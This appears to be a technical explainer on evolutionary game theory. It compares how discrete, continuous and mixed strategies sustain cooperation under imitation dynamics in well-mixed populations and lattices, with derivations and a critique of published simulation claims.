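Selection lowers average cooperation three times as much when there are only two strategies as when there is a continuum, because it can act only on differences between players, and cooperation levels vary less across a continuum than when players are limited to its two end points.

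The argument takes three steps. First, everyone in a large, well-mixed population receives about the same amount of help, so payoffs differ only because some players pay more than others. In one step of the Moran process, selection therefore lowers the population's mean level by

(δ/N) × c × variance of the levels present

Second, the variance within the population depends on how often mutation introduces new levels. Let V be the variance of the levels that mutation can produce. In a neutral population, two randomly drawn players inherited their level from the same mutant with probability 1/(1 + Nu), and otherwise their levels are independent. The average variance within the population is therefore V × Nu/(1 + Nu).

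Third, mutation pulls the mean back towards one half, by u/N times its distance from one half. Setting the two effects equal, and allowing for the fraction u of births that selection does not influence, gives

average cooperation = ½ − δNc × V × (1 − u)/(1 + Nu)

If the only levels are 0 and 1, both are ½ from the mean, so V = ¼. If all levels are equally likely, most are closer to the mean and V = 1/12. The factor of three is the ratio of these variances.

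A few intermediate levels produce much of the effect. The variance is 1/6 with three levels (0, ½ and 1) and 1/10 with eleven (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), so a simulation with eleven levels already comes close to the continuum when selection is weak.

According to the formula, the average falls about half as far below 50% with one mutation per generation (Nu = 1) as it does with rare mutations. The factor of three stays the same, because only V depends on which levels are available.

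### When selection is strong

The weak-selection formula for the continuum predicts an average cooperation level of zero at δNc = 6 and a negative level above that. The average can't be negative, so a different method is needed for stronger selection.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed that a population with very rare mutations spends almost all its time with everyone playing the same strategy. Its long-run behaviour then depends only on how often each mutant appears in a uniform population and how likely that mutant is to take over. Their theorem covers a finite number of strategies, so it applies to any grid of cooperation levels, however fine.

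*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, by Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), provides the formula used here for the chance of a takeover. It gives the ratio of the two fixation probabilities under Fermi imitation, for any pair of strategies at any selection intensity. The density below is calculated from their formula, but they did not publish it.

Take a higher level p and a lower level q. Players at p again trail players at q by

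(p − q) × [c + b/(N − 1)]

This gap doesn't depend on how many players are at each level, so it affects the odds equally at each of the N − 1 stages of a takeover. Multiplying the stages together gives

(chance that p takes over from q)/(chance that q takes over from p) = exp(−K(p − q))

where K = β[(N − 1)c + b].

Suppose that mutation is symmetric, so mutants at q appear in a population at p as often as mutants at p appear in a population at q. In equilibrium, the population switches from p to q as often as from q to p. Since switches towards less cooperation succeed more often, the population must spend less time at the more cooperative level. The ratio of time spent at p to time spent at q is exp(−K(p − q)). This holds for every pair of levels, so the density is proportional to exp(−Kp).

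The average level of cooperation on the continuum is then

1/K − 1/(exp(K) − 1)

and with only full cooperation and full defection it is

1/(1 + exp(K))

For small K these are close to ½ − K/12 and ½ − K/4, which match the weak-selection results.

The density has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the chance of finding a system at each energy level. Barton and Coe (2009) describe the same analogy for gene frequencies in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, with population size corresponding to inverse temperature. A small population is like a hot system, in which random movement often leads to unfavourable states.

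With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the two formulas give these averages.

| Population size | K | Continuum | Two pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 42% | 27% |
| 98 | 10 | 10% | 0.005% |
| 998 | 100 | 1% | practically zero |

### Small amounts of cooperation are hard to remove

A player at level 0.1 gives up a tenth as much as a full cooperator. The next table shows how often mutants at different levels take over a population of 98 full defectors, again with β = 0.1. A neutral mutant would take over 1.02% of the time.

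| Mutant's level | Chance of taking over | Share of the neutral chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.59% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.034% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |

A slightly cooperative strategy spreads among defectors almost as if it were neutral, while full cooperation almost never takes over. If full cooperation is the only alternative to defection, a population of defectors therefore very rarely changes. When strategies form a continuum, the population regularly moves to a slightly higher level of cooperation, and then usually back down.

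The 10% average therefore comes mostly from small contributions. The population spends 63% of its time below a cooperation level of 0.1 and only 0.7% above 0.5. Its average payoff is 0.2, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated fully. Cooperation persists in this population, but selection does not favour it and no positive level is stable.

As the population grows, this kind of cooperation disappears too. For large K the average is close to 1/K, so a population ten times the size cooperates about a tenth as much. With two pure strategies the decline is exponential, so the gap between the two columns widens quickly. A stronger response to payoffs has the same effect as a larger population, because β and N both raise K.

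A higher benefit b also raises K, because players can't receive their own help. If b rises from 3 to 30 in the population of 98, average cooperation falls from 10% to 7.9%.

This dependence on population size comes from imitation. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies players who compare their payoff with what they would have earned from the other action, rather than with another player's payoff. In the donation game without mutation, each player then cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(βc)), which is 47.5% for c = 1 and β = 0.1, regardless of population size. An introspective player can become a cooperator through a single mistake, whereas for cooperation to spread by imitation from one player to a whole population of N = 98, it needs a net gain of 97 cooperators.

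### What carries over from weak selection

At K = 1, the weak-selection formula is accurate on the continuum, where it gives average cooperation of 41.7% instead of 41.8%. For two pure strategies it gives 25% instead of 27%. At K = 10 the formula is useless. It puts the average three times as far below one half for two pure strategies as on the continuum, but that factor doesn't indicate how much cooperation remains. At K = 10, about 2,200 times as much cooperation remains on the continuum as with two pure strategies.

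The order of the strategies does carry over. Full defection is the most common level at every selection intensity, and each level is more common than all higher ones. The same derivation works for any prisoner's dilemma with expected payoffs, Fermi imitation and rare, symmetric mutation. The logarithm of the density then has the slope

β × {(N − 2)[p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)] + S − T}

The expression in square brackets is negative for every p, and S is less than T, so the density falls as p increases. This holds for any prisoner's dilemma and any population of at least two players.

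In games in general, the ranking of strategies under weak selection can change as selection becomes stronger. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) found that the ranking stays the same for two strategies in a two-player game, under any imitation rule of the kind they studied. With three strategies, it changed at least once in about a quarter of randomly generated games, and changes became much more frequent as they added strategies. They also proved that the ranking can change at intermediate intensities even when it is the same under weak and very strong selection.

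One example is a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a common pool, contribute and punish those who don't, or contribute nothing. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors outnumber them at moderate selection intensities.

Wu and colleagues explain such reversals by risk dominance. Under weak selection, a strategy's average share depends on the sum of its advantages and disadvantages against all the others, so a large advantage over one can make up for a small disadvantage against another. Under strong selection, the risk-dominant strategy wins each pairwise contest, however small its advantage. In the donation game, the two criteria give the same result because a lower level of cooperation risk-dominates every higher one.

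An example from the 2009 paper by Antal and colleagues shows how adding a third strategy to a prisoner's dilemma can make the two criteria give different results. Cooperators get 10 against each other and 1 against defectors. Defectors get 11 against cooperators and 2 against each other. Loners stay out of the game, so both players get 0 in any encounter with one. If selection is weak and mutations are rare, cooperators are the most common type, because they beat loners by a much wider margin than defectors do. But under strong selection with rare mutations, defectors replace cooperators and neither of the other types can invade them, so considering only weak selection would overstate how well cooperation survives.

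*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports almost no cooperation in simulations of repeated games at a selection intensity of β = 0.1. Cooperation needed much stronger selection, but declined again when selection became too strong.

### How much depends on the mutants

The density exp(−Kp) holds whether mutants appear at random over the whole interval or differ only slightly from their parents, provided that a mutation from p to q is as likely as one from q to p. With small steps the population explores the interval more slowly, but the long-run share of time it spends at each level is unchanged.

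The calculation is valid only if mutations are rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next mutant arrives. Antal and colleagues put the limit in their 2008 paper at far below 1/N² per update, which for 98 players means far less than one in 9,600. If the mutation rate stays fixed while the population grows, this condition eventually fails. A large population then contains many levels at once, and new mutants can maintain some cooperation even though selection is removing it.

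Unequal mutation rates affect how long a population spends at each strategy, even when all mutations are rare. In a three-strategy game with ten players, Fudenberg and Imhof reduced the rate at which players of one strategy mutate to others from 0.1 to 0.001 times a vanishingly small overall rate. The share of time the population spent at that strategy rose from 6% to 87%, although the payoffs were the same.

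García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, showed that a strong enough mutation bias can outweigh any payoff disadvantage, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. With two pure strategies in the donation game, cooperators become more common than defectors if mutations towards cooperation are more than exp(K) times as frequent as mutations towards defection. This threshold is 2.7 at K = 1 and 22,000 at K = 10, and a bias as large as the second would be hard to justify. In their two examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with punishment, cooperation fell when García and Traulsen replaced uniform mutation with alternatives they considered reasonable.

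On the continuum, a modest bias towards full defection is enough to remove most of the cooperation. In the calculation, mutants' levels are drawn uniformly from the interval, so full defection almost never arises and is no more common among mutants than any other single level. But "never help" is a simple rule, and players might adopt it far more often than "help 3.7% of the time". If mutants are more likely to appear at some levels than others, whatever their parents' level, the time the population spends at a level is proportional to the supply of mutants there multiplied by exp(−Kp).

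If a tenth of all mutants are full defectors and the rest are spread evenly over the interval, average cooperation at K = 10 falls from 10% to 4.7%. If half are full defectors, it falls to 0.9%, although it would be 25% without selection. A simulation can accidentally introduce this bias toward full defection if it gives mutants cooperation levels close to their parents' and resets negative values to 0.

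## Why does acting out a probability differ from earning its average payoff?

The averages for continuous strategies assume that players earn their expected payoffs. Players with mixed strategies draw their actions at random, which makes their payoffs noisy, so learners sometimes copy a more cooperative player who was lucky. In the prisoner's dilemma, this noise weakens selection against cooperation but doesn't reverse it. Other kinds of chance, such as having very few encounters before reproduction, can put cooperators at a greater disadvantage.

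### A new draw for every partner

Simulations of the three kinds of strategy use the payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r. These define a donation game in which cooperating costs r and gives the partner 1 + r. A player's total payoff here is the sum over all N − 1 partners. The two calculations below, one with a new draw for each partner and one with a single draw for all of them, are derived directly from these payoffs and are not published results.

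Suppose that two players' levels of cooperation differ by Δ. Over N − 1 partners, the more cooperative player pays rΔ(N − 1) more on average. The two also play each other, and there the less cooperative player receives (1 + r)Δ more than it gives. The less cooperative player is therefore ahead by

rΔ(N − 1) + (1 + r)Δ = Δ(rN + 1)

With r = 0.05, Δ = 0.2 and N = 50, the expected gap is 0.7.

If everyone's level is near one half, each partner's decision to help is like a coin toss, worth 1.05 or nothing. Over 49 partners, the difference between two players' totals has a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than seven times the expected gap. Almost all of this variation comes from how many partners happened to help, because each of a player's own decisions changes its total by only 0.05.

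The table shows what happens when the less cooperative player is the learner and imitation is strong (β = 10).

| Population size | Expected gap | Noise | Gap divided by noise | Learner copies the more cooperative player (mixed) | Same, with expected payoffs (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 0.13 | 45% | 0.09% |
| 500 | 5.2 | 17 | 0.31 | 38% | practically never |
| 10,000 | 100 | 74 | 1.35 | 9% | practically never |

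In the population of 50, a learner's choice of whom to imitate is close to a coin toss, whereas with expected payoffs the same learner would almost never choose wrongly. The gap grows in proportion to N once rN is well above 1, while the noise grows only as √N, so the ratio of gap to noise grows roughly as √N. Between N = 50 and N = 10,000 this ratio rises tenfold rather than the fourteenfold that √N alone would give, because the 1 in rN + 1 still matters at N = 50.

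Averaging payoffs over more rounds has the same effect as playing against more partners. If players in the population of 50 averaged their payoffs over 100 rounds before imitating anyone, they would see the gap about as clearly as players in the population of 10,000 do after one round.

The noise also depends on how much people cooperate. When a person cooperates with probability p, the variance of each decision is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The standard deviation when everyone's p is near 0.05 is less than half what it is at 0.5. Selection therefore acts more reliably when most people rarely cooperate, which is the state it pushes the population toward.

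### One draw for all partners

Now suppose that each player draws one action per round and uses it with everybody. In any round, each defector then earns exactly rN + 1 more than each cooperator, and players who take the same action earn the same. The difference between two players' payoffs therefore depends only on their own draws, not on the luck of having helpful partners.

Assume also that imitation is so strong that a learner always copies a role model who earned more and never copies one who earned less. If they earned the same, the learner copies with probability one half. Let the learner's level be p and the role model's a lower level q. The learner copies for certain if it cooperated and the role model defected, and half the time if both did the same:

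p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q) = (1 + Δ)/2

If the roles are reversed, the less cooperative player copies the more cooperative one with probability (1 − Δ)/2. For players at 0.7 and 0.2, this chance is 25%, compared with 75% in the original roles.

A learner copies the role model's probability of cooperating, not the action that produced the payoff. A player who cooperates with probability 0.7 but happens to defect earns as much as any other defector that round, and a learner who imitates that player will cooperate 70% of the time.

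For a less cooperative mutant, the ratio of the chance of losing a member to the chance of gaining one is

γ = (1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ)

It doesn't depend on r, the population size or the number of mutants, so the geometric formula for fixation applies. With N = 50 and Δ = 0.1, γ is 0.82.

| Mutant | Drawn actions | Expected payoffs | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooperative by 0.1 | 18% | 100% | 2% |
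| More cooperative by 0.1 | 0.001% | 0% | 2% |

The less cooperative mutant is nine times as likely to take over as a neutral one. The more cooperative mutant has about a one in 100,000 chance of taking over, but it would have no chance if players earned expected payoffs and imitation were equally strong.

The same ratio gives the long-run average level of cooperation if mutations are rare, change a player's level only slightly and are equally likely in both directions. The time the population spends at level p is then proportional to exp(−Kp), where K = 2(N − 1) when players act out their probabilities. For N = 50, average cooperation is 1.0%, however strong imitation is. If players instead earned their expected payoffs, with β = 10, K would be 1,715 and the average 0.06%. Acting out the probabilities leaves about 17 times as much cooperation, but selection still opposes it, and the average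 is far below the 50% of a neutral population. In a population of 10,000, the average falls to 0.005%.

These results depend heavily on how often players draw. Suppose one player at level 0.1 is among 49 full defectors, again with very strong imitation. If the player draws once per round, it defects in 90% of rounds and ties with everyone, so a defector who meets it as a role model adopts its level 45% of the time. If it draws anew for each partner, it ties only if it defects against all 49, so a defector adopts its level in only 0.3% of such meetings.

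### Heating up selection

Physicists use temperature to describe random disturbance, and Traulsen and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to Fermi imitation, with 1/β as the temperature of selection. As the temperature falls, imitation goes from being dominated by drift to following payoffs strictly. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) studied finite populations in which each player has a random number of interactions, so two players with the same strategy can earn different amounts. This randomness lowers the effective intensity of selection, which raises the temperature. They derived a simple approximation for the average effect, along with corrections to it.

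Their noise comes from the number of encounters rather than from drawn actions, but the drawn actions above have a similar effect. In the first calculation, with 50 players and a new draw for every partner, learners with β = 10 choose the less cooperative player 55% of the time. Learners who saw expected payoffs would do the same at β = 0.31, so the noise has raised the temperature by a factor of about 33. The size of this increase depends on the level of cooperation, because the noise is greatest at intermediate levels and disappears near full defection. A single temperature therefore only roughly describes a population whose level of cooperation changes.

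Why does noise matter less when selection is weak? Under Fermi imitation, the chance of copying someone who earned more by a small amount g is approximately

½ + βg/4

This is a straight line in g, so good and bad luck cancel out and the average chance of copying depends only on the average gap. When β is large, the curve flattens out at large gaps, so a lucky defector with an enormous lead is hardly more likely to be copied than one with a moderate lead. But luck can turn a cooperator's near-certain loss in the comparison into a win.

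The case of one draw for all partners shows this exactly. Let F be the Fermi probability of copying someone who earned rN + 1 more, the gap between a full defector and a full cooperator. A more cooperative learner copies a less cooperative role model with probability

½ × (1 − Δ) + F × Δ

Expected payoffs instead give the Fermi probability for a gap of Δ(rN + 1). The results for N = 50, r = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1 are as follows.

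| Selection intensity β | Drawn actions | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 97.1% |

The value for drawn actions lies on the straight line between ½ and F, and the Fermi curve curves above that line. Drawn actions therefore reduce the less cooperative player's advantage at every selection intensity, but never eliminate it. At Δ = 1 the two columns would be identical, because full cooperators and full defectors always take the same action.

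Weak selection plays the same role in models with other sources of randomness. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) shows that under weak selection, a model with random payoffs can be replaced by one with fixed payoffs. According to *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, averages are a safe substitute under stronger selection only if they are proven to produce the same dynamics.

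### Luck in whom you meet

Players who always cooperate or always defect can also have noisy payoffs if they meet only a few partners. In *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, Woelfing and Traulsen (2009) analysed the extreme case, in which each payoff comes from a single interaction. They proved that under weak selection a single interaction is equivalent to playing the whole population, and found that fixation probabilities differ when selection is strong.

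Consider a prisoner's dilemma in a large population where a share x cooperates. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each meet one random partner before a learner compares their payoffs. The cooperator earns more only if it met another cooperator and the defector met another defector, since R exceeds P. This happens with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 25%. If the learner compared expected payoffs instead, the defector's would always be higher, so under very strong imitation the learner would never copy the cooperator.

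This kind of luck helps cooperators only once there are several of them, because the first has no other cooperator to meet. A mutant with a mixed strategy is better off, because it can profit from its own defections even when it is alone.

In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miękisz (2018) gave each player k random partners. In an infinite population, having fewer partners makes individual payoffs more variable but doesn't affect how fast cooperators decline, because learners respond linearly to payoff differences and the variation averages out.

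The result changes if the two players being compared also play each other. The cooperator then helps the player it has to outperform, so its disadvantage grows from c to c + b/k, where k is the number of partners. With b = 3 and c = 1, the disadvantage is 1.75 with four partners and 4 with one. Cooperators disappear faster because of the same handicap they face in a small population, where they cannot benefit from their own cooperation, rather than because of noise.

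In the prisoner's dilemma this only speeds up the usual outcome, but in some games it changes which strategies survive. In the snowdrift game, cooperation is the best response to a defector, and cooperators and defectors normally coexist. But Hauert and Miękisz found that when each player has four partners, including its competitor, cooperators die out once the cost-to-benefit ratio exceeds 3/5.

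### When too few games are played

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, found a stronger effect against cooperation. In their version of the Moran process, s randomly chosen pairs play between reproductions. One player then reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and all payoffs return to zero. When s is very large, every player meets a representative set of partners, but when s is small, many players have not played at all and cannot reproduce.

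With s = 1, only the two players who have just met can reproduce. If both are cooperators, a cooperator reproduces for certain, and if both are defectors, a defector does. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T). The reward for mutual cooperation and the punishment for mutual defection therefore no longer have any influence.

Fitness equals payoff in this model, so payoffs must be positive. Adding 2 to every payoff of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 gives R = 4, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2. For ten players, Roca and colleagues' formulas give a lone cooperator a 0.34% chance of taking over if everyone plays everyone, and 0.03% if only one pair plays. A neutral mutant has a 10% chance. Playing only one game makes cooperation more than ten times less likely to take over, because the only encounter that counts is the one in which a cooperator does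 worst.

Defection can spread even when cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. In the paper's "Harmony" game, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0.01, while a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0.25 and the defector gets 0.75. With very few games per reproduction, defectors take over from almost any starting mix because they earn more than the cooperators they meet. About ten games between reproductions are enough to restore the normal result. In the paper's stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's choice, it takes about 100.

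So few players earn anything in this model that the population may be effectively tiny. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving everyone some fitness that did not depend on the game. When this background fitness was about as large as the fitness from the game, the advantage of defection in the stag hunt shrank but was still noticeable. When the background fitness was at least ten times as large, the process became almost random.

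Other studies of the stag hunt found the opposite. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) describes a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which every player was matched with one partner before selection acted. The population settled on mutual cooperation, although defection was the less risky choice and won when everyone played everyone. Miękisz later showed that the outcome also depends on population size and the mutation rate. In a stag hunt, two cooperators who happen to meet earn the highest payoff in the game, so others tend to imitate them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the highest payoff goes to a defector who has met a cooperator.

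Results can differ again on networks, where players interact only with their neighbours. *Games on graphs* (2013) compared random and average payoffs across 80 simulated configurations, 40 of each kind, and found that cooperation was generally higher with random payoffs. Cooperators on a network can form clusters and help one another. They don't have this advantage in a well-mixed population, so the comparison gives no reason to expect random payoffs to favour cooperation there.

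### Which noise disappears?

When players draw their actions at random, each has separate luck, which averages out as players have more partners. The shared shocks that Wang and colleagues studied in 2025 do not average out, so large shocks can let cooperators and defectors coexist even in the limit of a very large population.

In *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2016) proved that when large populations imitate successful players, strict equilibria remain stable however large the payoff shocks are. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone does worse. Whether shocks can help cooperation survive therefore depends on how they enter the learning rule, not just on their size.

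Noise can also come from the learners themselves, and this kind may not last. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* lets players' sensitivity to payoffs evolve in a large population. Its players adjust their behaviour by comparing payoffs, and those with higher average payoffs have more offspring. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma that started with completely insensitive players, sensitivity kept rising. Greater sensitivity would not remove the noise from drawn actions, though. In the calculation with one draw per round, learners already respond to the smallest difference in payoffs, but they still copy the more cooperative of two players nearly half the time if the two have similar levels of cooperation. To do better, they would have to observe more rounds before choosing whom to imitate.

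## What happens when the three kinds of strategy are compared directly?

A research group at Kyushu University in Japan has simulated discrete, continuous and mixed strategies under the same conditions. In small populations, runs with identical settings ended at different levels of cooperation, and they differed most when strategies were mixed. *A Study on Complex System* (Si, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the group, describes this result as greater uncertainty. In a later paper, the group makes the much stronger claim that this uncertainty leads to the emergence of cooperation. The well-mixed simulations don't support that claim, and on small lattices, mixed strategies had the most uncertain outcomes and the least cooperation.

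### Scatter in well-mixed populations

The Kyushu simulations use the donation game in which the helper loses r and the partner gains 1 + r. Players start with random strategies, so about half cooperate in the discrete case, and cooperation levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the other two cases. Players then imitate by the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1 (equivalent to β = 10), without mutation. The group ran each setting 100 times, letting each run settle for about 10,000 rounds before averaging the level of cooperation over 2,000 rounds.

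With 50 players, final cooperation levels varied most from run to run for mixed strategies, less for continuous ones and least for discrete ones. With 10,000 players, the variation nearly vanished and the three averages became almost identical, except at r = 0, where helping did not reduce a player's payoff and outcomes stayed random.

Without mutation, a population can't end below the lowest level of cooperation present at the start, which explains much of this pattern. If N players draw their levels uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the lowest averages 1/(N + 1). Some cooperation would therefore remain even if selection always brought the whole population down to the level of its least cooperative initial member.

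| Population size | Lowest starting level, on average | Exceeded in one run out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With discrete strategies, about half the players start at exactly 0, so perfect selection leaves no cooperation. Continuous strategies would end with a higher average and more scatter than discrete ones even if chance played no part after the initial draw. Both differences shrink roughly as 1/N.

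Mixed strategies can raise this floor during the run. Players draw their actions at random, which makes payoffs noisy, so the least cooperative player may copy someone else before anyone copies it. Its level of cooperation then disappears for good. In a population of 50, the least cooperative player starts about half a unit below the average of the others. If each player draws one action per round and imitation is very strong, this gap makes it three times as likely to be copied as to copy someone else, but its strategy still dies out roughly one time in three.

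Mutation would remove the floor by restoring lost levels of cooperation. In a population of 50 with expected payoffs added up over all partners, β = 10 and r = 0.05, cooperation averaged 0.06% in the long run with rare, small mutations, about one-thirtieth of what the initial draw alone leaves.

### Does the uncertainty make cooperation emerge?

Si and colleagues make a stronger claim in their paper on cooperative bots, where they cite these simulations and describe the uncertainty as "eventually leading to the emergence of cooperation". "Emergence" suggests that cooperation arises where there was little before. But the simulated populations started at about 50% cooperation, and selection reduced it in well-mixed populations. Cooperation stopped falling there when no lower levels were left in the population to imitate.

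The level of cooperation can't be negative, so if outcomes near zero vary between runs, with some ending at 0 and others at 5%, the average must be positive. Cooperation then persists in the weak sense, but selection may still oppose it.

Scatter between runs is weak evidence about selection, as the neutral case shows. If payoffs had no effect, final cooperation would average 50% for all three kinds of strategy. With discrete strategies, every population would end at 0% or 100%, so the standard deviation between runs would be 50 percentage points. On the continuum it would be 29 points. Drift alone would therefore produce the most scatter with discrete strategies, which is the reverse of the simulation results. Selection must have been removing cooperation in all three cases, most completely where full defectors were present from the start and payoffs were free of noise.

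A proper test of emergence would start close to full defection, allow mutation and measure how far cooperation rises. Selection would favour cooperation only if average cooperation exceeded one half. The Kyushu group's own discussion of the simulations is more cautious than the later sentence. The group warns that models limited to discrete strategies may overestimate how robust cooperation is.

### Clusters on a lattice

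On a lattice, players occupy the squares of a grid, and each plays with and imitates only its neighbours, so cooperators can benefit from clustering. The Kyushu group gave each player eight neighbours and joined opposite edges of the grid so that no player was on a border.

The group used grids of 2,500, 40,000 and 160,000 players. Final levels of cooperation again varied between runs on the smaller grids, and the differences between the three kinds of strategy shrank as the grids grew. On the small grids, mixed strategies consistently had the lowest average over 100 runs. The averages for discrete and continuous strategies were too close to tell apart reliably.

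The group followed 100 runs with mixed strategies, on a grid of 10,000 players with r = 0.05, to find out why such runs differ so much. In every run, cooperation started at 50% and fell as defectors exploited the scattered cooperators, until only a few compact clusters of cooperators survived. In some runs the clusters then expanded. The group picked out three runs in which the survivors cooperated with probabilities of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.99.

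A simple count suggests why these small differences mattered. At a straight edge between a cluster at level p and a region of full defectors, a player just inside the cluster has five neighbours in it, and a defector just outside has three. On average, the inside player earns 5 × 1.05p − 8 × 0.05p = 4.85p and the defector earns 3 × 1.05p = 3.15p, so the inside player leads by 1.7p. The table adds the noise in this lead, assuming players draw a new action for each partner. The final column is the group's result, and the other figures follow from the payoffs.

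| Level in the cluster | Average lead at the edge | Noise (standard deviation) | Lead divided by noise | Final cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.4 | Extinct |
| 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 5.7 | 55% |

The average lead hardly changes between cooperation levels of 0.86 and 0.99, but the noise falls by more than two thirds. Players in the most cooperative cluster almost always cooperate, so defectors at the edge seldom do well by chance. Small clusters are vulnerable at any level of cooperation because a corner player has only three neighbours in the cluster and trails a defector at the edge by 0.4p.

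The group suggests that the surviving clusters had different levels because the initial strategies happened to lie in different places on the grid. Three selected runs can illustrate this explanation but not establish it. Simulations that placed clusters of a chosen level among defectors would test it directly.

The low average of mixed strategies must come mainly from the noise in their payoffs. Mixed strategies also start with fewer highly cooperative clusters than discrete ones. In the discrete case, a grid of 10,000 players starts with about 20 three-by-three blocks made up entirely of full cooperators. On the continuum, only a tenth of the players start with a cooperation level above 0.9, and a block of nine such players almost never occurs. But continuous strategies started from the same levels as mixed ones and did about as well as discrete ones, so the rarity of these clusters can't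 explain much of the low average.

### Is clustering the cause?

The Kyushu group attributes part of the scatter to the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The coefficient is 0 on a square grid with four neighbours and 3/7 on one with eight. On grids of 10,000 players, mixed strategies gave widely scattered results with eight or 12 neighbours but not with four. The group then lowered clustering by rewiring connections at random while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. At r = 0.05, the scatter shrank as clustering fell.

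This second experiment is weaker than it looks because both the scatter and cooperation disappeared on the four-neighbour grid at these values of r.

| Kind of strategy | Extinction at r | Benefit as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.03 | 34 |
| Continuous | 0.05 | 21 |
| Mixed | 0.02 | 51 |

The rewiring experiment used r = 0.05, which is at or beyond all three limits. Cooperation also fell to zero with eight or 12 neighbours as clustering approached zero. Runs that all end in full defection necessarily agree, so the four-neighbour grid at r = 0.01 provides better evidence. Cooperation survived there with all three kinds of strategy, and the runs still agreed closely.

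Clustering alone cannot cause scatter, either. In a well-mixed population all players are neighbours, so the clustering coefficient is 1 at any size, yet the scatter nearly vanishes with 10,000 players.

The extinction limits also show that more scatter does not necessarily mean more cooperation. On this grid, the cost limit was highest for continuous strategies and lowest for mixed strategies. If uncertainty by itself promoted cooperation, the limit should have been highest for mixed strategies.

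Other studies disagree about how clustering affects cooperation. *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (2015) reports that when full cooperators and full defectors can coexist, more clustering helps whichever is in the majority, so it can also hurt cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma it analyses, clustering does not affect the share of cooperators. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, tested several families of networks and called the relationship "far from trivial". Their results depended strongly on the initial composition of the population, as the Kyushu group's lattice runs seem to.

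### Copying the best neighbour instead of a random one

Earlier comparisons ranked the three kinds of strategy differently. In *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups*, Kokubo, Wang and Tanimoto (2015) found considerable differences between them on networks. Kokubo's doctoral thesis in Japanese (小窪, 2019), *人間－環境－社会システムにおける協調創発過程とネットワーク互恵に関する基礎研究*, gives the details. It also describes a 2012 study in which Zhong, Kokubo and Tanimoto found that discrete and continuous strategies reach different outcomes in finite well-mixed populations as well as on networks.

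Kokubo simulated 4,900 players on seven types of network, running each setting 100 times. Players copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. In donation games, continuous strategies produced at least as much cooperation as discrete ones, and mixed strategies produced the most. The Kyushu group later found the opposite for mixed strategies on small lattices.

The imitation rule is a likely reason for the differences between the three kinds of strategy. In Kokubo's thesis, they became much smaller when Fermi imitation replaced copying the best neighbour. A player that copies whichever of its eight neighbours has the highest payoff tends to pick the luckiest one. Under the Fermi rule, the player compares itself with one neighbour chosen at random, who is as likely to have been unlucky as lucky.

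Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima, in *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, attribute the success of mixed strategies to "upset wins", lucky draws in which the more cooperative of two players earns more. They argue that these wins let more cooperative clusters survive the early rounds, when defectors spread fastest.

The ranking also depends on why players benefit from defecting. T − R is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S is the loss avoided by not helping a defector. Kokubo set each to zero in turn, which gives games on the border of the prisoner's dilemma. When P − S was zero, so that the only reason to defect was to exploit cooperators, players with intermediate levels of cooperation formed clusters and sustained some cooperation where discrete cooperators had died out. When T − R was zero, so that the only reason to defect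 was to avoid being exploited, intermediate levels disappeared, and continuous strategies often did worse than discrete ones. Mixed strategies usually still did better than discrete ones, which Kokubo attributes to upset wins.

In these simulations too, on networks where a few players have very many connections, the final level of cooperation under continuous and mixed strategies varied from run to run when only the fear of exploitation remained. Kokubo and his co-authors suggest that the outcome depended on how cooperative the well-connected players happened to be at the start.

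### Cooperation that rises from almost nothing

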